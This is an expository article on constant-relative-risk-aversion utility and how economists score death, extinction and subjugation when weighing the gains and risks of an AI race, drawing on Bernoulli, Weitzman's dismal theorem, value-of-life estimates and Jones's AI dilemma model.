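# Placing death, extinction and total subjugation on a constant-relative-risk-aversion utility scale

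## Risk-averse utility and the gamble of an AI race

Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility is a family of curves that economists use to turn a person's yearly consumption (food, housing, travel and everything else the person uses up) into a number for how good that consumption is. Economists mostly use it to study saving, insurance and investment, but more recently they have applied it to advanced AI, where the possible outcomes run from enormous wealth to human extinction. The curves rate only levels of consumption, so they don't cover being dead or living under someone else's permanent and total control. A modeller who wants to include these outcomes has to choose numbers for them, and that choice can determine the result. The result can also depend on the shape of the curve. The economist Charles Jones found that the gains from AI can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction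 on one common curve, but that the conclusion changes sharply on a curve that bends more.

### Expected utility

The curves are based on expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when you don't know what will follow from your choice. You give every possible outcome a number, its utility, with higher numbers for outcomes you prefer. For each available act, you multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the products, then pick the act with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a simple example. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. With a 60 percent chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so you carry it.

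The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the utility of a sum of money can't simply be the sum itself. His Latin paper appeared in English in *Econometrica* as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that had an even chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. He reasoned that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth you already have. Adding up such gains gives a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same.

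On that curve, even a fair bet lowers the player's expected utility. Someone who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 on a coin toss will end up with 50 or 150. By Bernoulli's rule, that prospect is worth the square root of 50 × 150, or a little under 87 ducats, so taking the bet is equivalent to losing about 13. For someone who owns 200 ducats, the same bet is equivalent to losing only about six.

### The CRRA curves

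Bernoulli's logarithm is one member of the CRRA family. The general formula is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ln c when γ = 1,

where c is consumption, u(c) is its utility, ln is the natural logarithm and γ (gamma) is the risk-aversion coefficient. Some papers write θ or η for the same number. In the definition that *Why wait?* (2026) uses, the coefficient is the percentage by which marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, falls when resources rise by 1 percent. So if your neighbour consumes twice as much as you do, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her as to you when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3. Because γ stays the same at every level of consumption, a person on one of these curves treats a gamble over, say, a fifth of her consumption the same way whether she is rich or poor. Hence "constant relative". Most economic models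 of individual decisions assume preferences of this kind, as Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, points out.

Set today's consumption at 1, and the formula gives these utilities:

| Consumption | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | −0.01 | −0.00005 |
| 10 | 2.30 | −0.1 | −0.005 |
| 1 (today) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −10 | −50 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −100 | −5,000 |

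The minus signs are harmless, for a reason given below. The differences between rows are what matter. With log utility, every tenfold change in consumption raises or lowers utility by 2.30. At γ = 2, a tenfold rise from today's consumption adds 0.9, the next tenfold rise adds 0.09, and any further increase, however large, could add only another 0.01. In the other direction, the first tenfold fall lowers utility by 9 and the next lowers it by 90. At γ = 3, a hundredfold fall from today's consumption lowers utility ten thousand times as much as a hundredfold rise increases it.

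For any γ above 1, then, utility has an upper limit but no lower limit. Log utility rises without limit, though slowly, and falls without limit as consumption nears zero. With γ below 1, utility also rises without limit, but it is finite at zero consumption. At γ = 0.5, for example, the formula becomes 2√c, so utility is 0 at zero consumption and 2 at today's consumption.

Because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, you may refuse a gamble no matter how large the prize. Suppose γ is 2 and a coin toss would halve your consumption on tails and raise it as much as you like on heads. Tails has a utility of −2, and heads has a utility just under 0 at best. The average is therefore below −1, the utility of your current consumption, so you refuse. Growiec and Prettner (2025) apply this point to AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which studies how much existential risk a benevolent planner would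 tolerate for faster growth. They argue that an explosion of growth is worth much less when γ is above 1, because even extremely high consumption yields only finite utility.

Unbounded utility curves also have problems. Levy notes that a person whose utility has no upper bound would give up a guaranteed $100 million for a one-in-a-million chance at a large enough prize. A person whose utility has no lower bound would take one cent for sure over a coin toss between $100 million and some tiny fraction of a cent. Economists have mostly dismissed both results, and Levy suggests this is because the amounts are unrealistic. The prize might have to be 10^100 dollars, when all the wealth in the world is roughly 10^15, and nobody can own a ten-billionth of a dollar. In an AI race, this defence is weaker for curves with no lower bound, because people can die.

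### The break-even risk

Take a choice between a safe option and a gamble. The gamble ends in a losing outcome with probability r and in a winning outcome otherwise, so its expected utility is (1 − r) × u(win) + r × u(lose). The break-even risk, r*, is the value of r at which the gamble is exactly as good as the safe option. Multiplying out, the condition is

u(win) − r* × [u(win) − u(lose)] = u(safe),

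and solving for r* gives

r* = [u(win) − u(safe)] / [u(win) − u(lose)].

The gamble is the better choice only when the probability of losing is below r*. In the umbrella example, the gamble is leaving the umbrella at home, the win is staying dry with nothing to carry, and the loss is getting wet. This gives r* = (10 − 5) / (10 − 0), or 50 percent. Rain is 60 percent likely, so you take the umbrella.

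Adding 100 to all of the utilities leaves each difference in the formula unchanged, so r* doesn't change either. Multiplying them all by 7 also leaves r* unchanged, because the 7 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. In expected utility theory, adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes no decision. So it doesn't matter that the γ = 2 and γ = 3 columns of the table contain only negative numbers. Growiec and Prettner subtract 1 from the numerator, writing (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which sets the utility of today's consumption to 0 and moves the ceiling from 0 to 1/(γ−1). This doesn't change any choice between levels of consumption.

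The constant has to be added to every outcome, though, including the losing one. Without it, when γ = 2, utility is negative at every level of consumption, so assigning zero to death would rank death above every possible life.

Unlike an added constant, the distances between utilities affect the choice, and ranking the outcomes doesn't determine those distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy changes the umbrella utilities to 8 for staying dry and unencumbered, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 2 for getting wet, which leaves the ranking the same. But r* is now (8 − 4) / (8 − 2), or 67 percent, so you leave the umbrella at home if the chance of rain is 60 percent.

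Suppose the safe option keeps consumption at today's level, winning multiplies it by ten and losing cuts it to a tenth. Using the CRRA table, the break-even risk r* is 2.30 / 4.60, or one in two, with log utility. It is 0.9 / 9.9, or one in eleven, with γ = 2, and one in 101 with γ = 3. If losing instead cuts consumption to a hundredth of today's level, the break-even risk drops to one in three with log utility, 0.9 percent with γ = 2 and about 0.01 percent with γ = 3.

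### Racing, and what it means to lose

In an AI race, the gamble is racing to reach advanced AI first at extra risk, and the safe option is restraint, which means accepting a slower path or an agreed share of the benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the racers' goal as control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Whoever controls AGI first might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination.

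Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is a bad bet, but they begin by presenting the case for it as a table of payoffs. Two rivals who both hold back get 3 each. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both race they get 2 each. On those payoffs, each rival does better by racing whatever the other does. They warn that only the order of the numbers means much. The order is enough to show that racing is the better choice for each rival, but calculating a break-even risk also requires knowing how far below 3 the 0 really lies.

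The same gap appears in models of firms. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies in a crowded enough market will race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Whether that value is negative depends on the number the modeller assigns to doom.

Restraint is also risky, because a rival may race anyway. If restraint leads to the same losing outcome with probability q, the break-even risk of racing rises from r* to r* + q × (1 − r*). A player with an r* of 10 percent who sees a 5 percent chance of losing through restraint should race at any risk up to 14.5 percent.

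Death here means that one person dies while the rest of the world goes on. Extinction means that every human dies. Total subjugation means that people live under the permanent control of a rival state, a small group or an AI system. Many writers class extinction and subjugation together as "existential" outcomes. Growiec and Prettner, for example, count both extinction and an irreversible slide into a drastically worse state, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a stable global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes. Coming second in an AI race need not lead to any of these outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a winner, perhaps a liberal democracy, might largely leave other states alone.

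A consumption curve does not assign a utility to death, extinction or total subjugation. Bernoulli came close to treating death as the zero point of the curve, since he counted food as a possession and so held that nobody possesses nothing "unless he starves to death". But the CRRA formula has no finite value at zero when γ is 1 or more, and *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) restricts its CRRA analysis to outcomes some distance above zero for that reason. When γ is below 1, the formula does give a value at zero, but that is the utility of having nothing to consume, and people can die rich. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that utility drops to zero at death, and they keep consumption above a subsistence minimum so that being alive never scores lower than being dead.

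Extinction raises a further problem because the curve describes only one person's consumption. It does not account for how many people die or for the people who would have lived later.

Subjugation poses a different problem because the curve does assign it a value, but probably the wrong one. A subjugated population could consume more than people do today, and the curve would then rank subjugation above the present. Bernoulli described a similar case, in which a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom values a further gain more than a poorer free man does. He set the case aside as an exceedingly rare exception.

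This bears on a well-known argument for restraint that the engineer Eric Drexler made in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk and later an article. If AI brings abundance, a guaranteed share of it is worth nearly as much as the whole, so a gamble for the whole risks a great deal to gain very little.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) has a formal version, in which reaching a deal matters far more than one's share of it under log utility. Going from half of everything to all of it adds ln 2, or 0.69, whether the total is ten times today's wealth or a thousand times. The article version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* includes the caveat that most people would care much less about doubling a vast windfall than about doubling what they have now, which would make the gain smaller still. The break-even risk of losing the race is 0.69 divided by the sum of 0.69 and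 the utility lost in going from half to defeat. If that loss is 0.69, racing is worth it at any risk up to 50 percent. If it is 6.9, the limit is about 9 percent, and if it is 69, about 1 percent.

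## Zero consumption as an infinitely bad outcome

The simplest way to score a losing outcome is to keep the CRRA curve unchanged and treat losing as zero consumption. When γ is 1 or more, this makes losing infinitely bad, so the break-even risk is zero and no prize can justify any added risk.

Several economists see this as a fault in the formula, but it fits many people's view that no amount of money justifies some losses.

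### Losses that no prize can offset

Jonathan Schell argued for this view in *The fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war. He wrote that ordinary risks fall within human life, while extinction would end the life in which any purpose can matter, with no second chance. In his view, the stake is infinite even if the probability is small, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that we have no right to gamble with extinction, and that we should treat the possibility that a nuclear war would cause it as morally the same as certainty.

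If extinction is instead scored as a finite loss, a large enough rise in consumption can justify some risk of it. Suppose you use log utility and score extinction as equal to a hundredfold fall in consumption, a loss of 4.61. An even chance of a hundredfold rise then exactly makes up for an even chance of extinction. You would even accept a nine-in-ten chance of extinction if the alternative outcome were a 10^18-fold rise, absurdly large as that is. Scoring extinction as a bigger finite loss increases the rise you would require, but some rise would still be enough. With γ above 1, utility has a ceiling, which limits how much risk any rise can justify, though every rise justifies some. A finite loss therefore can't represent the view that no amount of wealth could justify even a small added risk of ending humanity.

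A finite loss also counts for little when its probability is very small. If the worst outcome lowers utility by a million units, a one-in-a-billion chance of it lowers expected utility by a thousandth of a unit, and almost any other difference between two options will outweigh that. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000), Graciela Chichilnisky showed that the standard axioms of expected utility can lead to criteria that are insensitive to rare events, and she proposed new axioms that require sensitivity to both rare and frequent events.

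Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, find that expected utility theory gives ethically unacceptable results at both plausible and low levels of risk aversion. At plausible levels, a catastrophe can dominate the evaluation even when its probability is negligible. At low levels, the catastrophe drops out of the evaluation as its probability goes to zero. Someone who doesn't truncate the utility curve accepts the first problem rather than the second.

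### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known result about unbounded losses comes from climate economics. The economist Martin Weitzman worried that standard cost-benefit studies gave too little weight to the worst climate outcomes. His 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, models two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, C, is the uncertain amount that remains after climate damage.

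He asked how much of today's consumption you would give up to deliver one extra unit, for certain, to the future. On a CRRA curve, an extra unit is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C, so the price is

price = β × E[C^(−γ)],

where β discounts the future and E means the average over all possible values of C, weighted by their probabilities. With γ = 2, an extra unit is worth 1 at today's consumption, 10,000 at a hundredth of it and a million at a thousandth. A one-in-a-million chance of falling to a thousandth therefore adds as much to the average as a near certainty of staying where we are.

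Whether the price is finite depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as C falls. If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known spread, they shrink fast enough for the price to be finite. But you have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread could be wider than your estimate. Averaging over the spreads consistent with the data gives a different distribution, called Student's t. It looks much like the bell curve in the middle, but it has a "fat tail", meaning that the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink only as a power of how extreme they are. More observations make the power higher but never make the tail thin.

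The value of an extra unit, meanwhile, grows exponentially as ln C falls, and an exponential eventually outruns any power. The following figures take γ = 2 and a tail that shrinks as the tenth power:

| ln C | Consumption (today = 1) | Relative probability | Value of an extra unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 / 22,000 | 10^−10 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 0.05 |
| −20 | 1 / 485 million | 9.8 × 10^−14 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 23,000 |
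| −40 | 1 / (2.4 × 10^17) | 9.5 × 10^−17 | 5.5 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^18 |

The products keep growing, so their sum is infinite. In the first row, someone who now consumes $50,000 a year would consume a little over $2 a year, which nobody could survive on. The infinite price comes entirely from consumption levels at which everyone would already be dead.

Weitzman therefore cut the curve off at a starvation level, D, below which people die. Under his dismal theorem, the price of a sure future unit of consumption grows without limit as D approaches zero, however many observations you have. If γ is above 1 and damages grow steeply enough with temperature, the share of consumption you would pay to remove the uncertainty approaches 100 percent. Weitzman did not think anyone should pay that much, but he thought the result showed that the treatment of the worst cases could matter more than the discount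 rate, which climate economists had been arguing about for years.

He also thought the theorem might apply to other catastrophes, including "runaway computer systems", pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation. He judged climate change the most worrying.

### The VSL-like parameter

Weitzman based his choice of D on the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut. His version, λ (lambda), is measured in multiples of yearly consumption. If you need an extra 1 percent of your yearly consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, your λ is 100.

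He set the utility of death to 0 and shifted the CRRA curve so that it reaches 0 at D:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − D^(1−γ)) / (1−γ) for C at or above D.

For a small risk, the extra consumption must exactly offset the expected loss of life. Marginal utility is 1 at today's consumption, so this condition is λ = u(1). With γ = 2, it becomes λ = 1/D − 1, or D = 1/(1 + λ). D is then about a hundredth of today's consumption if λ is 100, which was Weitzman's rough reading of the VSL studies, and about a thousandth if λ is 1,000.

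Weitzman needed a value of λ for civilisation, or even for life on Earth, and he presumed it would be much higher than 100. He doubted that anyone could estimate it to better than a factor of ten, and an error that large matters a great deal. With γ = 2, the share of consumption you would pay to remove a catastrophe of probability q is qλ / (1 + qλ). He worked out one case, a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe with λ at 1,000, and got 83 percent. The same formula gives the other payments below. The last column applies his curve to a race that either multiplies consumption by ten or ends in death, with today's consumption as the safe option.

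| λ | Cut-off D | Payment to remove a 0.5% risk | Break-even risk of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 33% of consumption | 0.89% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 83% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% | 0.009% |

The bound removes the infinity, but the answer still depends almost entirely on λ. Weitzman made the same point in a reply to William Nordhaus, the economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change. Nordhaus (2009) had argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem's conditions were too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain scenarios. Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that cutting off the curve or the tail easily removes the infinity, but leaves a very large number whose size depends on where you made the cut.

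He also made an argument from unequal stakes. If two equally credible advisers disagree about whether your house needs full fire insurance, it makes sense to buy it, because an uninsured fire would cost far more than an unnecessary premium. By the same reasoning, a policymaker who considers thin and fat tails equally likely should lean towards the policy that suits fat tails.

### What an infinite loss does to a race

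Weitzman's model has a continuous range of bad futures. A race is simpler because each option has some probability of losing, and those probabilities are enough to work out what an infinite loss implies.

Let p be the probability that racing ends in a losing outcome, and q the probability that restraint does. Let A be the average utility of racing when it doesn't end that way, and B the same for restraint. Score every losing outcome as −M. Racing then has an expected utility of (1 − p)A − pM, restraint has (1 − q)B − qM, and the difference is

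racing minus restraint = (1 − p)A − (1 − q)B − (p − q)M.

The first two terms contain the prizes and stay the same as M grows. If p is larger than q, the third term lowers the difference without limit, so restraint is better once M is greater than [(1 − p)A − (1 − q)B] / (p − q). If p is smaller than q, the third term raises the difference without limit, so racing is better once M is large enough. For any finite A and B, then, a large enough M favors the option with the lower total probability of a losing outcome, regardless of which CRRA curve is used to score the prizes.

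For example, suppose racing has a 2.1 percent chance of a losing outcome and would otherwise multiply consumption by a thousand, while restraint has a 2.0 percent chance and would otherwise double it. With log utility, restraint is better only when M is above about 6,100. Racing is much better at a loss of 69, the largest in the earlier examples. An infinite loss is therefore a much stronger assumption than a very large one.

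If restraint is completely safe, the player should never race, even if racing carries only a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing. If restraint is more likely than racing to end in a losing outcome, the player should race, even if winning would leave them poorer than they are now. The prizes matter only when the two probabilities are equal. The break-even risk of racing therefore falls to q, the chance of losing through restraint. In the earlier example q is 5 percent, so the player who would have raced at any risk up to 14.5 percent will now race only if the risk is below 5 percent.

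This rule does not always favour caution. Someone who treats extinction as an infinite loss in order to argue against racing may find that the rule requires her to race, because she thinks a rival's AI is slightly more likely than her own to kill everyone. If she puts the risk from racing at 10 percent, she must race if the risk from restraint is 10.1 percent and hold back if it is 9.9 percent. The decision depends on that small difference, but nobody can estimate either risk to a tenth of a percentage point.

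The rule also adds together the probabilities of different kinds of losing outcomes. Suppose racing has a 4 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of total subjugation, while restraint has no chance of extinction and a 6 percent chance of subjugation. The total chance of losing is 5 percent for racing and 6 percent for restraint, so the rule picks racing. But if extinction is a loss of M and subjugation a loss of 0.1M, the expected loss is 0.041M for racing and 0.006M for restraint, so restraint is better. Even with unlimited losses, you have to decide how bad the losing outcomes are compared with each other.

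All of this relies on M growing towards infinity. If you write in minus infinity from the start, any option with some chance of a losing outcome has an expected utility of minus infinity. You can still prefer an option with no such chance, but if both options carry a risk, their scores are equal and the difference between them is undefined. A 90 percent chance of extinction is then ranked no worse than a one-in-a-million chance. Schell's remark about fractions of infinity has the same implication, because if every fraction of the stake is infinite, halving the risk gains nothing. Asteroids and pandemics threaten us whatever we do about AI, so no real option is free of risk.

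So a defender of the infinite loss needs the growing M. Antony Millner's paper on Weitzman's theorem, *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), uses a similar device in a footnote. Millner cuts off the worst climate outcomes at a finite point, finds the best policy, and then moves the cut-off outwards. When the expected loss is infinite under every policy, the best policies can converge only to spending all of today's consumption on prevention.

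### Objections to the tail and to the price

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) traces the dismal theorem to two assumptions. The first is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption nears zero. The second is that the uncertain variable has no bound, so the probabilities of very low consumption can form a fat tail.

Nordhaus uses a simpler model to show that a fat tail alone doesn't make expected utility infinite. If the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, expected utility is finite as long as k + 2 is greater than γ. It is finite with k = 1.5 and γ = 2.5, and infinite with k = 1 and γ = 3.5. To see which case is more realistic, Nordhaus looked at ten-year falls in output per head across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1 percent of country-years.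 Under most of his estimates of the tail, the theorem would apply only if γ were 4 or more, which he considers higher than the risk aversion people normally show.

This evidence is useful for wars and depressions but doesn't help much with an AI race, because every country in the data had survivors and some output, even in the worst cases. The worry in a race is a definite chance that everyone dies. If we score that as zero consumption, welfare diverges even without a fat tail, since Millner points out that any positive probability of zero consumption is enough when γ is 1 or more. Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids among the exotic events that might deserve attention, though he finds no proof that climate change is such a case.

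The economist Ross McKitrick objects that the price of insuring the future becomes infinite only in the extreme case where the worst possible outcome is a total loss of consumption, which would leave nobody to collect the insurance. In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, he measures the change in consumption exactly, where Weitzman used a logarithm, and assumes that all changes between a worst and a best case are equally likely. With γ = 2, a best case of a 50 percent rise and a worst case of a 95 percent fall, he finds that people would pay 13.3 percent of current consumption for the insurance.

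I don't think that rescues the calculation.

The 95 percent cut-off is itself a choice. With a 99.9 percent fall, the value of one sure future unit in McKitrick's formula rises to 6.7 units today. The dead can't collect insurance, but that point applies to sending goods to the future. In an AI race, people can also pay to make extinction less likely, which is worth a great deal to those who would otherwise die.

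### Why the objection to the curve holds

Millner's CESifo working paper sorts the criticisms of Weitzman by whether they attack the theorem's relevance to policy, the fat tails, or the shape of the utility curve.

Karp and others argued that the theorem is irrelevant to policy because the infinite price applies only to the first tiny transfer. If you can set aside 1 percent of today's consumption for the future with certainty, future consumption can't fall below 1 percent of today's level, and with γ = 2 the next unit is worth at most 10,000 units today. Millner agrees with the mathematics but doubts that anyone can make such a transfer with certainty. If a catastrophe can still destroy what you set aside, the total amount you would pay, not just the price of the first unit, can again grow without limit.

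The criticisms of fat tails also depend on modelling assumptions. A different starting assumption about the unknown spread gives a thin tail, and physical limits may keep temperatures bounded at any given date. But the models behind the physical-limits argument assume that consumption stays above zero at any finite temperature, and Millner notes that people would then still be consuming when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If some temperature would kill everyone, and it has some chance of occurring, the divergence returns.

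Only the criticism of the curve holds. Millner notes that Karl Menger showed in 1934 that a utility function must be bounded to rank every possible gamble. Kenneth Arrow later showed that, for gambles with a finite average payoff, a lower limit is enough for a risk-averse person's curve. CRRA curves have one only when γ is below 1. Millner argues that economists have turned a convenient tool into a theory of what is good. The axioms of expected utility don't specify a curve, so economists should use a different one if the CRRA curve doesn't match how bad they think a catastrophe is. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) gives the exact conditions a curve must meet for expected utility to stay finite under heavy tails. Some curves stay finite at zero consumption even though they have high risk aversion elsewhere.

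Nordhaus illustrates the problem with a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. A CRRA curve with γ above 1 makes zero consumption infinitely bad, so it implies that we should spend the money however small the probability of impact, even if it is 10^−20. He thinks societies tolerate a tiny chance of zero consumption when preventing it would be ruinously expensive, and he compares this with the finite value that health economists put on avoiding a statistical death.

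People's choices about small risks also suggest that death is not infinitely bad. With a VSL of $10 million, a person accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for about $1,000. If death were infinitely bad for her, no sum would be enough. In Weitzman's formula, leaving the utility curve uncut means setting D to zero, which makes λ infinite, and no study of what people accept for small risks has found anything like an infinite value. This evidence is close to decisive for a single person's death, and it is why many economists use the VSL to set a finite value for death.

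An infinite loss is easier to defend for extinction than for one person's death, because a person can reasonably gamble with her own life and still hold that nobody may gamble with everyone's. Millner adds that a society's loss can be infinite even when every member's loss is finite. In his example, people differ in how risk-averse they are, and there is no upper limit to how risk-averse someone can be. Each person's utility is finite even at zero consumption, but the few most risk-averse people have losses so large that the total can diverge even while consumption is still above zero. He uses this to question Nordhaus's inference from the small sums spent on asteroid defence, since the few people who make such decisions are unlikely to include the most risk-averse. However, Millner accepts that it may be unreasonable to assume risk aversion has no upper limit.

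Buchholz and Schymura (2010) argue in an earlier version of their paper that limiting what we pay to avoid catastrophic risks can itself be an ethical imperative. For example, a government that followed the growing M would close every hospital to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, and patients would die for a benefit that would almost certainly never come.

A constraint can also prevent some losses from being traded for gains. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) compare global warming with asteroid collisions that could cause human extinction, and show that a criterion based on Chichilnisky's axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome. This avoids arithmetic with infinities. But if the restriction excludes every option that leaves extinction possible, it excludes every option in an AI race. If it allows options with a small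 enough risk, someone has to choose the limit, and a limit of 1 percent still lets a large enough gain justify a risk of 0.9 percent.

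## Death as a state with its own value

Economists who study risks to life mostly treat death as a separate state with its own utility, rather than as an infinite loss or an absolute constraint. They estimate how much better a year of life is than death from how much people want to be paid to accept small risks of dying. Charles Jones uses this approach to find that AI could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, and that the acceptable risk is much smaller when the utility function is more curved.

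### Rosen's two states

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, starts with a person who has no heirs and may have a fatal accident. If she survives, she gets utility a(c) from consuming c. If she dies, it makes no sense to ask what she consumes, so Rosen gives death a constant utility, M. With a chance p of surviving, her expected utility is

p × a(c) + (1 − p) × M.

Subtracting M from the value of both states doesn't change her choices. Her expected utility becomes p × u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M. Death now has a value of zero, and u(c) measures how much better it is to live on c than to be dead.

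When the utility of death is set to zero, the value of survival depends on how far above zero the utility curve for the living is placed. A constant added to the utility of life but not of death doesn't cancel when the two are compared, and a larger constant makes survival worth more relative to consumption.

### The constant ū

When γ is above 1, the CRRA formula needs an additive constant because without one it gives every life a negative utility. If death is set at zero, expected utility is the probability of survival, p, times a negative number, so it is highest when p is zero. With log utility, whether life is better than death depends on the unit of consumption, because ln c is zero at one unit. Death has a higher utility than life for anyone living on less than $1 a year if consumption is measured in dollars, and for anyone living on less than $1,000 a year if it is measured in thousands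 of dollars.

The remedy is to add a constant, ū (u-bar), to the utility of living:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

When γ is above 1, ū is also the curve's ceiling.

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, used this curve to explain why health care rose from 5.2 percent of US spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. Many earlier studies of longevity left out the constant, which limited them to values of γ between 0 and 1. Including it let Hall and Jones use γ = 2, which they took from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply. On that curve, as people get richer, a third car adds little, but an extra year of life adds as much as the one before, so they spend a growing share of their money on staying alive. With γ close to 1, the optimal health share in the model falls over time, whereas the actual share rose. This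 counts somewhat against log utility, though health insurance also affects spending, and Hall and Jones acknowledge that studies of individual Americans find health spending rising much more slowly than income.

To choose ū, you need to know what a year of life is worth in consumption. Losing a year costs u(c). Dividing by marginal utility, u′(c), converts that into units of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year:

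v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

With CRRA utility plus a constant ū, the value of a year of life as a multiple of that year's consumption is v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), or ū + ln c when γ = 1. If utility were a straight line through zero, v would be 1. It is normally higher because the first dollars you spend in a year do far more for you than the last.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) takes v from the value of a statistical life (VSL). A VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live is $250,000 per year of life. Average US consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Setting v to 6 at today's consumption gives a ū of 6 with log utility, 7 with γ = 2 and 6.5 with γ = 3.

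All three curves therefore give the same value for a year of the average American's life today, but different values for anyone richer. If her consumption doubles to $80,000, a year of her life is worth 6.7 years of that higher consumption with log utility, 13 years with γ = 2 and 25.5 years with γ = 3.

With γ = 2, this is the same curve that Weitzman cut off at D. If λ is 6, his formula D = 1/(1 + λ) puts the cut-off at one seventh of today's consumption, which is also where Jones's curve crosses zero. But Weitzman gets his λ of 100 by comparing a whole life with one year's consumption, whereas Jones compares a year of life with a year's consumption. Jones's comparison suits an AI race better, because winning would presumably raise consumption for many years. It also allows much more risk. If a race either multiplies consumption by ten or kills everyone, the break-even risk at γ = 2 is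 13 percent (0.9 / 6.9) with λ at 6 and 0.89 percent with λ at 100.

### How long to keep using AI

In Jones's simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the arithmetic short, he lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected utility is

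e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)) × N/ρ,

where c₀ is today's consumption, N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. N and ρ multiply everything, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

Now consider one more year. With probability δ it destroys the utility of being alive, an expected loss of δ × u(c). If people survive, consumption is higher by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c). The extra year is worth it as long as the gain is at least as large as the loss. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) turns this into a rule: keep using AI until

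v(c) = g/δ.

Consumption grows while AI is in use, and as people get richer, they value their lives more in consumption terms. They stop using AI when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, five times the growth rate the US has averaged over the past 150 years, and tries yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he describes as "completely made up". With a 1 percent risk, g/δ is 10, so v has to rise from 6 to 10:

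| γ | ū | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, v rises by one each time ln c does, so raising v from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2 and initial consumption set to 1, v is 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen only 57 percent.

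At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should use the AI under any of the three curves. The same formula gives a threshold of 10 percent divided by 6, or 1.67 percent a year. Jones fits every curve to the same value of life today, so in this model the decision to start using the AI depends on the VSL alone, and γ affects only when to stop.

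A planner with log utility accepts a total extinction risk of 1 − e^−(1 − 6δ/g). Oddly, this total rises as the yearly risk from the AI falls, because the planner runs the AI for so much longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the planner runs it for 140 years and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the growth and risk.

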